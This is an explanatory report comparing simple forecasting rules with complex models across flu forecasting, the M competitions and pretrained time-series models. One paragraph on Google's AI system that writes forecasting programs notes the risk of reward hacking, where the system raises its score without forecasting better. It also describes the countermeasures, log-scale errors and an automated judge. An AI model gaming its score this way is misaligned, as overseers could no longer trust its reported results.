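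Kandula and Shaman then forecast flu up to four weeks ahead, first from official figures alone and then with the corrected Google estimates added. Adding the estimates lowered the error at every horizon, in every season and in all but two regions, which suggests that the searches contained information not yet in the official figures. Some of the gain may have come from the random forest, though, because the forecasts from official figures alone used a standard time-series model without one. Kandula and Shaman also designed their correction years later, when they already knew how Google's model had failed.

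Even so, it is hard to blame the failure on complexity alone. When Kandula and Shaman put a second model on top of Google's, the errors shrank. Google also added complexity when it went from 45 queries to about 160, but only by adding more of the same kind of input. Adding queries cannot show that people have started to search for a different reason, but comparing the estimates with official figures each week can. Katsikopoulos and colleagues go too far when they write that any model making substantial use of past data would have had Google's problem with the swine flu. A model can learn from past winters and still start each forecast from the latest report. Overfitting may well have contributed, though, because choosing 45 queries out of 50 million makes accidental matches more likely.

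Forecasters still use search data, but they combine it with other sources. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026) combines Google searches with traditional disease data to predict when outbreaks will begin. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in its *season summary 2025 presentation* that emergency department visit data improved its flu model more than Google symptom searches or wastewater measurements did. The model was roughly a weighted sum of hospital data and emergency visits from one and two weeks earlier, so it was not much more complex than recency, but it used a second source of recent data.

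### Recency as the official benchmark

CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, nearly every year since the winter of 2013–14. Teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts each week in real time, so nobody can tune a model to outcomes that are already known. They now mainly forecast the number of flu patients admitted to hospital in each state, up to about a month ahead. CDC's baseline for comparison is the recency heuristic with an uncertainty band.

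Teams submit ranges, and the main score is the weighted interval score, which is lower, and therefore better, for narrow ranges that contain the outcome. The score for one range is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time, the penalty is ten times the distance by which it misses. A range of 90 to 110 admissions therefore scores 20 if the outcome is 100, but 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 if the outcome is 115. A range of 80 to 120 scores 40 in both cases. The full score is a weighted average over several such ranges and the error of the central forecast. Evaluators divide it by the baseline's score, so a relative score below 1 means that a model beat the recency baseline.

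Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that only 6 of 23 models beat the recency baseline in the first season, compared with 12 of 18 in the second. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that 12 of 39 models beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, a stricter test than beating it on average.

CDC relies on an ensemble, which combines all the teams' forecasts. It came second in 2021–22, fifth in 2022–23 and seventh of 39 in 2025–26. Some individual models do better each year, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review from June 2026, found that no type of model was consistently best. In the earlier seasons, when the target was doctor visits, statistical models that extrapolate from past data generally did better than machine learning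 and than mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads. The review found no consistent difference in the more recent seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. Ensembles did better overall across the decade.

Those early seasons fit Gigerenzer's view fairly well, since the target was what Google Flu Trends had tried to estimate and machine learning had no advantage. The later seasons fit it less well. For example, Influpaint is a diffusion model, the kind of AI model that generates images. It treats the rest of a flu season as the missing part of a picture and fills it in. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that in 2023–24 its relative score was 1.10, worse than recency, and that its 50% ranges contained the outcome only 29% of the time. After its developers refined the training data and the method, its relative score in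 2024–25 was 0.71, and it ranked first of 36 models by unadjusted score. Repeatedly seeing live results probably helped the developers, though two seasons are too few to separate their improvements from luck.

European results are similar. RespiCast, a forecasting hub that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched in 2023, covers 26 countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) found that RespiCast's ensemble consistently beat a recency baseline in its first two winters, although its forecast ranges were somewhat too narrow. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026) found that most of the German models also beat simple benchmarks.

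The models do worst at turning points. Many of the German models predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would change direction in late January, but they did so in mid-February. In the United States, the FluSight ensemble's 95% ranges missed the rise of late December 2025 and the fall of mid-January 2026. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that ranges had also missed the outcome most often at that season's peak. This isn't evidence for recency, which by design never predicts a turn. But it does mean that much of the advantage of complex models comes from the periods between turns, when flu keeps moving in the same direction.

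People betting on flu have not done better. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi forecast infectious disease less well than simple baselines, even though bettors can react at once to news that a standard model never receives. If flu is too unstable for algorithms to predict well, as Gigerenzer argues, it seems to be too unstable for amateurs to predict well too.

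### Forecasting programs written by AI

In November 2025 Google returned to flu forecasting with a system called Empirical Research Assistance. Aygün and colleagues (2025) had introduced it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* for scientific problems in which a computer can score each attempt. For epidemics, researchers give it past data and a measure of forecasting accuracy. Google's large language model, Gemini, then writes a program to make the forecasts rather than making them itself. The system runs the program on the past data, scores it, and prompts Gemini for an improved version. It explores thousands of versions in a branching search that concentrates on the promising ones. Some branches start from a written description of a known method, and others combine two methods or draw on the scientific literature.

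The first test on epidemics was retrospective and used COVID-19 hospital admissions from 2024–25. The system's weighted interval score (lower is better) was 25.9, 11% below the 29.1 of CDC's ensemble. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that almost all of this gain came from revised data. Google's programs had used the final figures, while the teams in the ensemble had used the first-released ones. Where CDC had later revised the latest figure by more than 25%, the programs' score was 31% better than the ensemble's. Where the revision was 1% or less, the two scored the same. Nine of the 1,430 forecasts accounted for a fifth of the difference. Gigerenzer's group had given the recency heuristic the same unfair advantage in its headline comparison with Google Flu Trends.

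A live test avoids this problem, because the final figures do not exist yet. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test through the 2025–26 season for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung and airway infections. The team's system wrote a varied set of programs for each disease, which the team combined into an ensemble. They submitted forecasts every week for every state, up to four weeks ahead (Google Research, 2026). RSV was the hardest to prepare for, because the system had little past data to learn from.

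A system that rewrites programs thousands of times to improve a score may find ways to raise the score without forecasting better, which researchers call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues found that measuring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. On that scale, predicting 10 admissions when there are 20 counts as much as predicting 1,000 when there are 2,000, so a few large states at the peak of the season cannot dominate the result. They also added an automated judge to check that a program meant to implement a particular theory of how disease spreads did so.

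The combined forecasts consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reports that the combined forecasts had the best average accuracy of the season for all three diseases. For flu there is also an official ranking. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) announced that Google's model came first in CDC's evaluation, in which CDC's own ensemble came seventh. The official ranking matters because Nicholas Reich, the statistician who ran the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, was a consultant to Google's project and a co-author of the paper. RSV had no public leaderboard as of April 2026.

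CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors to the ensemble, so Google was partly competing against its own forecasts. This probably didn't make Google's result look better than it was, because if its good forecasts had any effect on the ensemble, they would have made it harder to beat.

The result counts against the bolder reading of the stable-world principle, that complex algorithms lose their advantage in unstable situations such as flu, because the winning method was far more complex than Google Flu Trends. Searching thousands of programs for those that fit the past carries much the same risk as searching 50 million queries, but Martinson and colleagues reduced that risk by combining different programs, whereas the version in the COVID-19 study had selected a single model. The new programs also received fresh hospital figures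 every week, as the recency heuristic does.

It is less clear how far the result will carry over to other seasons. The CDC classed 2025–26 as a moderate season, and Bracher and Funk warn that the relative performance of models can change markedly over time. Lauren White said in a talk in the Center for Health Security's *June Summer Series 2026* that a single model can perform very differently from one season to the next, even with the same target and the same kinds of input. White also noted that flu models had been improving relative to the baseline, while COVID-19 models had got worse since 2024–25.

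*Outbreak Outlook* (Rivers, 2026) reported in mid-November that 11.3% of flu tests in the United States were positive, compared with less than 2% in the same week of 2025. A forecaster who repeated last year's figure would have been wrong by more than nine percentage points. Recency, which repeats the previous week's figure, would have predicted 10.1% and been wrong by 1.2 points. Models that have learned the usual timing of flu from past winters will do well in the 2026–27 season only if they give more weight to the latest reports than to the calendar.

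## What have forecasting competitions shown about simple and complex methods?

Simple methods won the first large forecasting competitions, but complex methods won later ones, after they began to learn from thousands of series at once. The best-known competitions are the M competitions, named after their organizer, the researcher Spyros Makridakis. Competitors see the past values of many series, such as monthly sales or yearly population figures, and the organizers score their forecasts against later values. This scoring meets Gigerenzer's demand for out-of-population prediction.

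| Competition | Series | Most accurate method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (1982) | 1,001 | Exponential smoothing | The simplest methods at least matched 16 more complex ones |
| M2 (1987–89) | 29 | Combined forecasts | Experts with inside information did worse |
| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Theta | Less than 10% better than the benchmark |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | Hybrid of smoothing and a neural network | Nearly 10% better than a combination of three simple methods |
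| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | Gradient-boosted trees | 22.4% better than exponential smoothing |
| M6 (2022–23) | 100 assets | No type of method stood out | 23% of teams beat equal odds |

### Exponential smoothing and the early competitions

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and uses it as the forecast. After each new observation, the forecaster updates it:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level,

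where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.4 and a shopkeeper's level is 100. If she sells 110 items today, the level rises to 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 100 = 104. If she sells 99 tomorrow, it falls to 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 104 = 102, which is her forecast for the day after. With α at 1, the method is the recency heuristic. With α near 0, the forecast hardly moves.

In the earlier example of a mean that jumps from 2 to 5, smoothing with α = 0.4 is as accurate as the four-period average while the mean is stable, with an expected squared error of 1.25. After the jump, smoothing recovers faster at first, with expected squared errors of 4.49, 2.42 and 1.67 over the next three periods, compared with 6.31, 3.50 and 1.81 for the average. Other versions of smoothing add a trend, a "damped" trend that gradually flattens out, or seasonal factors.

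Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, found that simple methods of this kind predicted better than more sophisticated ones on 111 series. The main sophisticated rival was the Box-Jenkins method, in which a statistician studies each series and picks an equation for it from a large family called ARIMA. The statistician has to choose using one short, noisy series, and the equation that fits it best may not forecast best. Statisticians still had reason to be surprised, because exponential smoothing gives the best possible forecasts for one member of the ARIMA family, so a search through the whole family should apparently never do worse. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the published comments on the study showed "disbelief and disinterest rather than scientific curiosity". Makridakis responded by inviting the critics to submit their own forecasts.

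In the first competition, seven experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 series, as Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) describe in *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods*. A simple form of exponential smoothing outperformed Box-Jenkins, and averages of several methods also did well. Armstrong and Lusk, in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, point out that all the methods extrapolated from past values, because the organizers had no data on causes. The competition therefore could not test whether complex models would forecast better with such data.

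The second competition let forecasters use their judgment. Five participants forecast 29 series in real time and could draw on inside information from companies and their knowledge of the economy. According to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, the participants' judgment did not improve on the statistical forecasts. This result fits poorly with the part of the stable-world principle that expects human judgment to do well under uncertainty. But the test may have been unfair, because the organizers multiplied the companies' figures by undisclosed numbers to keep them confidential. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) concede in *The M6 forecasting competition* that this may have made it hard to apply judgment.

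### The Theta method

The winner of M3 was new but still simple. The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000, combines a long-run trend with a smoothed estimate of recent values. It has four steps after the forecaster has removed any seasonal pattern:

1. Fit a straight line to the whole series.
2. Make a second series by doubling each value's distance from the line.
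3. Extend the line, and forecast the second series with exponential smoothing.
4. Average the two forecasts and put the seasonal pattern back.

Suppose the values are 9, 13, 15 and 15. The best-fitting line runs through 10, 12, 14 and 16, so it predicts 18 next. Doubling each value's distance from the line gives 8, 14, 16 and 14. Smoothing these with α = 0.5, starting from 8, gives a forecast of 13.75. Theta averages 18 and 13.75 to get a forecast of about 15.9, which allows for a little more growth than the recency heuristic's forecast of 15, the last value.

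For the period after that, the line rises to 20 and the smoothed forecast stays at 13.75, so the average rises by 1, half the slope of the line. Theta is therefore close to exponential smoothing with half the past trend added. Halving the trend reflects a cautious assumption that growth will continue more slowly.

On the 3,003 time series in the M3 competition, early neural networks' forecasts were 3.4% less accurate than those from smoothing with a damped trend, according to a review by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong.

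### Does complexity raise error by 27%?

That review, *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), is the broadest case for simple methods. Green and Armstrong found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, errors were on average 27% larger for complex methods than for simple ones. Gigerenzer and his co-authors cite this figure in their paper on flu. Green and Armstrong concluded that clients who want accuracy should accept forecasts only from simple procedures that research has validated.

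Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from this definition. An election model that adds up 27 equally weighted variables therefore counts as simple. So does averaging many forecasts, although they note that Brighton and Gigerenzer see this differently. The definition matters for the stable-world principle because whether a manager understands a model has no direct bearing on how many quantities the model must estimate. Green and Armstrong asked other researchers for more evidence, especially evidence against their conclusions, but added few of the suggested studies. Those studies typically measured complexity by the number of variables, so they did not count as comparisons under the definition.

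They also rated the methods themselves and published the ratings. They called their estimates crude and did not claim that their search was comprehensive. One research team disputed their interpretation of its study's results on neural networks.

The 27% average also depends heavily on which complex methods each study included. Green and Armstrong calculate that simple methods reduced error by 34% in M1 and 27% in M2, but by barely 1% in M3. They suggest that by M3 competitors had learned how hard smoothing was to beat, so fewer entered complex methods that had failed badly before. If so, the large early margins mostly reflected how bad some complex methods were, and the next two competitions gave a better idea of how well a good one could do.

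### The M4 hybrid

M4 ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Simple methods again did well, but the winner was more complex. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) notes that all six pure machine-learning entries did worse than a benchmark that combined three simple methods. *The M4 Competition*, the organizers' paper, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The winner, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and was close to 10% more accurate than the three-method benchmark.

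Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes how it works:

1. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of each series and its seasonal factors. Each series has its own smoothing coefficients.
2. The program divides the recent values by the latest level and the seasonal factors, then takes logarithms. A series in the hundreds and one in the millions now look alike.
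3. A neural network predicts how far the coming values will be above or below the level. It is the same network for a large set of series, such as all the monthly ones.
4. The program reverses the logarithm and multiplies the prediction by the level and the seasonal factors.
5. It averages the forecasts from several training runs and from the last few stages of each run.

Suppose ice cream sales have a level of 200 and July sales are usually 1.5 times the level. If the network predicts 2% growth, the forecast for July is 200 × 1.02 × 1.5 = 306.

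Smyl trained the smoothing coefficients and the network together, so each adjusted to the other. He found that the network fitted accidental seasonal patterns unless the level was smooth, so he added a penalty for levels that jumped around too much. He thought he might not have won without the penalty.

The hybrid fits Castle and her co-authors' argument about adaptability. Its forecast always starts from a level that follows the latest data, so when the mean shifts, the forecast soon shifts too. The network only has to predict movement relative to that level. The hybrid did poorly on daily and weekly series. Smyl later traced part of the problem to smoothing coefficients that had not changed enough during training, and when he made them adjust faster, the hybrid matched the best benchmarks on those series.

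The 10% margin makes the win look more decisive than it was. The runner-up used machine learning only to weight standard statistical forecasts. Makridakis and his co-authors later acknowledged that a plain median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the top two entries.

### Learning from thousands of series at once

Smyl's network is a global model, which learns one set of weights from many series. Earlier forecasters usually fitted a separate, "local" model to each series. Ben Taieb and Taylor suggested training a single disease model on many regions, which would also make it global, and they cited the top M4 entries as examples of the approach. They also objected that Gigerenzer's group had tested recency on only one series, which made it hard to draw general conclusions.

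Global models help because pooling data from many series can reduce estimation error. Suppose a retailer wants to know how much sales of one product rise in the week before Christmas. She has five years of records, and the rise varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An estimate from that product alone will typically be off by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If she pools 1,000 products, the random variation nearly cancels out and she learns the average rise almost exactly. The average is biased for any one product, but if products typically differ from it by 3 points, it is still a better estimate than one based on the product's own history. A complex global model can do better still by learning which products differ from the average, for instance that sales of toys rise more than sales of milk.

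M5 suited such models well. Walmart supplied more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten stores, along with prices, holidays and other events. Competitors forecast the next 28 days for each product in each store, and the organizers added these forecasts up into totals for departments, stores and states, for 42,840 series in all. In scoring, they gave more weight to products that brought in more money.

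The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, used gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the previous ones. Im built 220 models and forecast each series with a plain average of six of them. His error was 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing, the best of the organizers' 24 benchmarks. Makridakis and colleagues report that all top 50 teams beat that benchmark by more than 14%, and that all of their methods were machine learning.

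Most entrants did not benefit from complexity. Of 5,507 teams, only 48% beat the recency heuristic and only 7.5% beat exponential smoothing. Another 257 teams had made forecasts that would have beaten exponential smoothing but chose different ones for the final test, probably because their results on earlier data were misleading.

Part of the winning margin also came from information that exponential smoothing did not have. When the organizers added data on promotions and special events to a version of exponential smoothing, its error fell by 5.7%. Some of the top methods also used ideas from simpler ones. The fifth-placed team rescaled its forecasts so that each department's average in each store matched that of the previous 28 days, which is a recency rule applied to a whole month.

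The winning methods' advantage over exponential smoothing was also uneven across products. Exponential smoothing did better than nine of the top 50 teams, including the runner-up, when methods were compared by their average rank across all series, regardless of how much money each product brought in. A shop that cared equally about every product would have gained much less from the winning methods.

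### Stability, data and a live market

M5 shows that complex methods can lose nearly all their advantage without any change in the world. The top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by 40% on average when forecasting Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% for individual products. The stores and weeks were the same, so the world was about equally stable in both cases, but sales of individual products were noisier. Many products sell only a few units a day, or none, so chance dominates their figures. The victories of simple methods in M1 and M3 are therefore weak evidence that instability made complex methods lose, especially since many of those series were short and competitors mostly fitted them one at a time.

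M4 drew on the same broad kinds of series as M3, including economic and financial ones whose means and trends shift. A complex method still won once it had many more series to learn from. This is evidence against the bolder reading of the principle, in which complex methods lose their advantage on unstable problems, but only modest evidence, because the winning method relied on exponential smoothing to follow the shifts.

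M5, by contrast, fits the principle well, since the data were plentiful and the four weeks to forecast directly followed years of similar ones. Competitors worked on it from March to June 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting shops around the world, but they were predicting sales from May and June 2016. The competition therefore did not test how well their models would have forecast sales during the pandemic.

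M6 was a live test, so nobody could have known the outcomes in advance. From March 2022 to early 2023, teams made forecasts every four weeks for 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, using any data they liked. The year was turbulent, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For each asset, teams gave the probabilities that its return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%, which requires no data.

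Only 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start beat this benchmark over the whole year, and only three beat it in all 12 rounds. One reason was overconfidence. The score increases with the forecast's distance from the outcome, so lower is better. On average, equal odds score 0.16, while a team with no skill that gives an asset a 100% chance of finishing in the top fifth scores 0.40. Even the 38 successful teams were overconfident, since outcomes they considered highly likely happened less often than they predicted. Averaging the teams' forecasts removed enough of these errors to beat the benchmark.

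The teams also chose investments, and 29% of them beat a portfolio that held all 100 assets equally. Forecasting scores had almost no correlation with investment scores (0.04). Makridakis and colleagues found little sign that machine learning had an advantage over traditional time-series methods. Among the top fifth of forecasters, 14 teams used machine learning and 12 used time-series methods. The 14 entries that relied on judgment alone had worse investment results on average than the data-driven ones, though 14 entries are too few to settle the matter.

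Instability is only one possible reason equal odds were so hard to beat. Traders look for patterns in prices, and when they find one, their buying and selling tends to remove it. A market could be almost unpredictable even if the economy never changed. M6 also measured only how assets ranked against one another over four weeks, so its results don't show whether complex models can predict returns in other ways. And many teams barely tried to adapt. By the last round, only 28% of the forecasts were new, and the rest were carried over from earlier rounds. All five winners of the forecasting prizes had updated theirs every round.

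## Do pretrained forecasting models beat simple methods on data they have never seen?

Pretrained forecasting models usually beat simple methods on series that were not in their training data. On one of the main public benchmarks, two leading models make errors about 17% and 23% smaller than those of a good combination of classical methods. The advantage shrinks on short monthly series and can vanish when the forecast is only one step ahead or when most of the data are zeros.

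Developers train these models, called time-series foundation models, once on millions of numerical series and then apply them zero-shot, meaning without any training on the new data. The global models that won M4 and M5 also learned from many series, but competitors trained them on the same series they had to forecast.

### How a pretrained forecaster works

Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe Amazon's model of that name. It has 120 million weights, few enough to run on a cheap laptop. It turns a new series into a forecast in five steps:

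1. It subtracts the series' mean, divides by the standard deviation, and compresses the result with a function that works like a logarithm for large values. If a shop's daily sales average 200 with a standard deviation of 50, a day with 300 sales becomes 2 and then 1.44. A freak day with 1,200 sales becomes 20 and then 3.69, so it can't dominate the rest.
2. It cuts the series into patches of 16 consecutive values and adds each value's position in time and a mark for missing data. Two years of daily sales make 46 patches.
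3. It converts each patch into a longer list of numbers and passes these through a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Some layers combine information from different times in the same series. Others combine information from related series at the same time, such as prices, holidays or the sales of other products.
4. For every future day it produces 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. The 90% quantile is a value that sales should stay below nine times out of ten.
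5. It reverses the scaling. A scaled forecast of 1 becomes 200 + 50 × 1.175, or about 259 sales.

The weights stay the same throughout. The developers set them beforehand by having the model forecast the later part of each training series and penalizing its errors. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high. A forecast of 120 gets a penalty of 18 if the outcome is 140 but only 2 if it is 100. The average penalty is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast one time in ten, as it should for a 90% quantile.

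The training data included about 50 million series derived from real sources, such as electricity meters, taxi trips, weather records, Wikipedia traffic and the M4 competition. The developers added more than 20 million synthetic series. Some combined random trends and cycles, and others came from simulating exponential smoothing and similar processes. The developers also linked many of the synthetic series, sometimes with a delay, so the model could learn how one series can help predict another.

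Google's TimesFM 2.5 also works with patches and trained on both real and synthetic series, but it forecasts each series separately and does not use extra information such as promotions. The first version of Chronos was closer to a language model. It converted scaled values into tokens from a fixed set, then predicted one token at a time (*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, 2025).

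### How large is the advantage?

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasting methods on 100 tasks, from electricity demand to hospital admissions. The baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday.

The error measure for single-number forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a method's average miss by the average change from one cycle to the next in the past data. If a shop's sales differ by an average of 20 from those of the same weekday a week earlier, forecasts that miss by an average of 15 have a MASE of 0.75.

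The skill score is the average percentage by which a method reduces the seasonal naive forecast's error. Suppose a method halves the error on one task and cuts it by 2% on another. The error ratios are 0.5 and 0.98. Their geometric mean is 0.7, so the skill score is 30%. The win rate is the chance that the method beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

| Method | Skill score, single-number forecasts | Win rate, single-number forecasts | Skill score, quantile forecasts |
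|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 30.2% | 76.1% | 42.2% |
| TiRex (another pretrained model) | 30.0% | 77.0% | 42.6% |
| Combination of classical methods | 16.4% | 47.7% | 20.7% |
| ARIMA | 11.6% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Theta | 11.0% | 33.3% | 5.5% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.3% | 33.1% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Recency heuristic | −16.7% | 18.2% | −45.4% |

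Chronos-2's error is 23% smaller than the classical combination's (64.5% of the seasonal naive forecast's error, compared with 83.6%). TimesFM 2.5's error is about 17% smaller than the combination's. The combination is a strong baseline, of the same kind as the median of four methods that nearly matched the winners of M4. It is also slow, taking about 147 seconds to forecast 100 series, while Chronos-2 took less than one second on a graphics processor.

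The same Amazon researchers lead the work on fev-bench and Chronos-2, so results from another group's benchmark are useful. GIFT-Eval, which comes from researchers who develop the rival model Moirai, has 97 tasks, with an emphasis on frequent measurements and long horizons. In results Ansari and colleagues published in October 2026, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 30.2% and TimesFM 2.5 has 29.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

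On GIFT-Eval, all three classical methods were worse on average than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. ARIMA scored −7.4%, exponential smoothing −21.2% and the combination −52.6%. The combination still had a higher win rate than the seasonal naive forecast (36% against 29%), so it must have made some very large errors, perhaps by extending a trend over hundreds of steps. This suggests that long horizons are risky for classical methods that extrapolate, and that repeating the last cycle can be safer.

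### Did the test data leak into training?

A pretrained model has an unfair advantage when it is tested on data it trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes several cases. In one study of energy data, Chronos's error was 40% lower than that of the best model without pretraining, but Chronos had trained on the dataset. The creators of another benchmark unknowingly included three datasets that TimesFM and two other models had trained on. On the datasets that had not leaked, the best pretrained model's advantage was only between 0.3% and 14%.

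Fev-bench requires developers to report any overlap between their training data and its test data. Its organizers replace the affected scores with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. They did this for 10% of TimesFM 2.5's tasks, 28% of those of the newest Moirai model, and none of Chronos-2's. When they left out Moirai and dropped the ten tasks that had leaked to any other model, the ranking stayed the same. But the method depends on honest and complete reports. It also ignores training on the same data at a different frequency, such as hourly figures when the test uses daily ones.

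An experiment by Ansari and colleagues is more convincing because it does not depend on anyone's record-keeping. They trained a version of Chronos-2 only on synthetic series, which cannot contain the answers to a test on real data. It had a skill score of 32.9% on fev-bench, compared with 35.2% for the equivalent version trained on both real and synthetic data. The synthetic-only version still scored twice as high as the classical combination. The developers may have adjusted their synthetic data in response to benchmark results, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

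The experiment also suggests why pretraining helps. If a model can do nearly as well without training on any real series, most of the benefit can't come from memorizing past recessions or epidemics. It seems to come from training on many kinds of trends, cycles and relationships, which lets the model recognize similar patterns in new data.

Researchers can also test models on data from after the models were trained. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends this and compares results on data from before and after June 2024. Two time-series foundation models were about as accurate on the newer data, with a change of less than 2%. Neither model had trained on the test series from either period, so the comparison can't show how much leakage would have helped them.

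### Are the comparisons fair to simple methods?

Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from extra information, such as promotions, holidays and weather. The classical methods in the table use only past values of the series. The M5 organizers found that such information also improved exponential smoothing. When Ansari and colleagues made Chronos-2 forecast each series alone, its skill score on fev-bench fell by 4.1 points, to about 31%. Even then, its error was about 18% smaller than the classical combination's, and TimesFM 2.5 achieved a similar margin without extra information.

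Computing limits also held the classical methods back. Shchur and colleagues gave them only the last 1,000 values of each series and capped the cycle length at 200 steps. A daily cycle has 288 steps in five-minute data and 1,440 in one-minute data, so the classical methods probably could not learn the daily cycle in 13 of the 100 tasks. On four tasks the combination ran out of time, so it received the seasonal naive forecast's score.

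Giving every frequency, from minutes to years, equal weight makes these limits matter less. For quantile forecasts, it reduces Chronos-2's margin over the classical combination from about 34% to 27% and raises the combination's win rate from 46% to 53%. Classical methods therefore do relatively better on slower series, such as monthly sales or yearly emissions, but they still lose on average.

A supporter of the stable-world principle could reasonably object that the overall score is not a test of uncertainty, because the benchmark mostly contains stable problems. Energy, cloud computing and retail supply 66 of its 96 datasets, and much of this data follows daily and weekly cycles. However, Chronos-2's lead over the combination hardly changes when every domain counts equally, which gives much more weight to health and economics.

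### Epidemics

Epidemics are a harder test because outbreaks can start, stop and change direction suddenly. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, measles and Zika. TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest median errors at short, medium and long horizons, and the naive forecast had the highest. At the shortest horizon (seven days, four weeks or six months, depending on the data), Chronos-2's average rank was 2.0 and TimesFM's was 2.4. The next best model, a neural network trained on each dataset, averaged 5.7.

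However, most of the comparison models were weak. Panja and colleagues left them at their default settings and trained the neural networks for a fixed 50 passes through the data. They also didn't include exponential smoothing or ARIMA, so the naive forecast was the only classical method.

Panja and colleagues describe the naive forecast in EpiCastBench as repeating the last observation, but some of its errors seem too large for that. For Belgian COVID-19 cases over the final week, its typical error was 291 cases a day per region, compared with about 4 for TimesFM and 5 for a simple linear model. Unless the last day before the forecast was an outlier, repeating it could produce errors that large only if cases then jumped by hundreds, and the other models could hardly have predicted such a jump so precisely. The errors look more like those of a forecast that repeats a long-run average. If so,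 EpiCastBench provides little evidence about the recency heuristic.

The pretrained models were less dominant on small datasets with many zeros. On Chile's COVID-19 dataset, which covers only 97 days and is 71% zeros, the naive forecast had a MASE of 1.17, compared with 1.31 for Chronos-2 and 1.83 for TimesFM. The naive forecast also beat both models on monthly dengue cases in Brazil, where a method based on decision trees did best. Panja and colleagues suggest that older machine-learning methods are better suited to the sudden outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases than to the more regular course of airborne ones.

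*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compares ARIMA with 17 neural models on about twenty years of flu data from ten US regions. The models forecast the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which Google Flu Trends had also tried to estimate. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the models.

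| Method | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.981 |
| Chronos, best early version, no training on flu | 0.151 | 0.483 | 1.247 |
| PatchTST (a transformer), trained on flu | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.722 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on M4, then trained on flu | 0.130 | 0.337 | 0.677 |
| MultiFoundationCore, a combination of models | 0.118 | 0.306 | 0.627 |

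ARIMA slightly beat Chronos one week ahead, but at four weeks ARIMA's error was 59% larger than Chronos's. The latest figures contain most of what a forecaster needs for next week, so a complex model has little to add. At four weeks, a forecaster also has to judge how the season will develop, and training on other series helps more. Pretraining PatchTST on M4 made no difference at one week but reduced its error by 6% at four.

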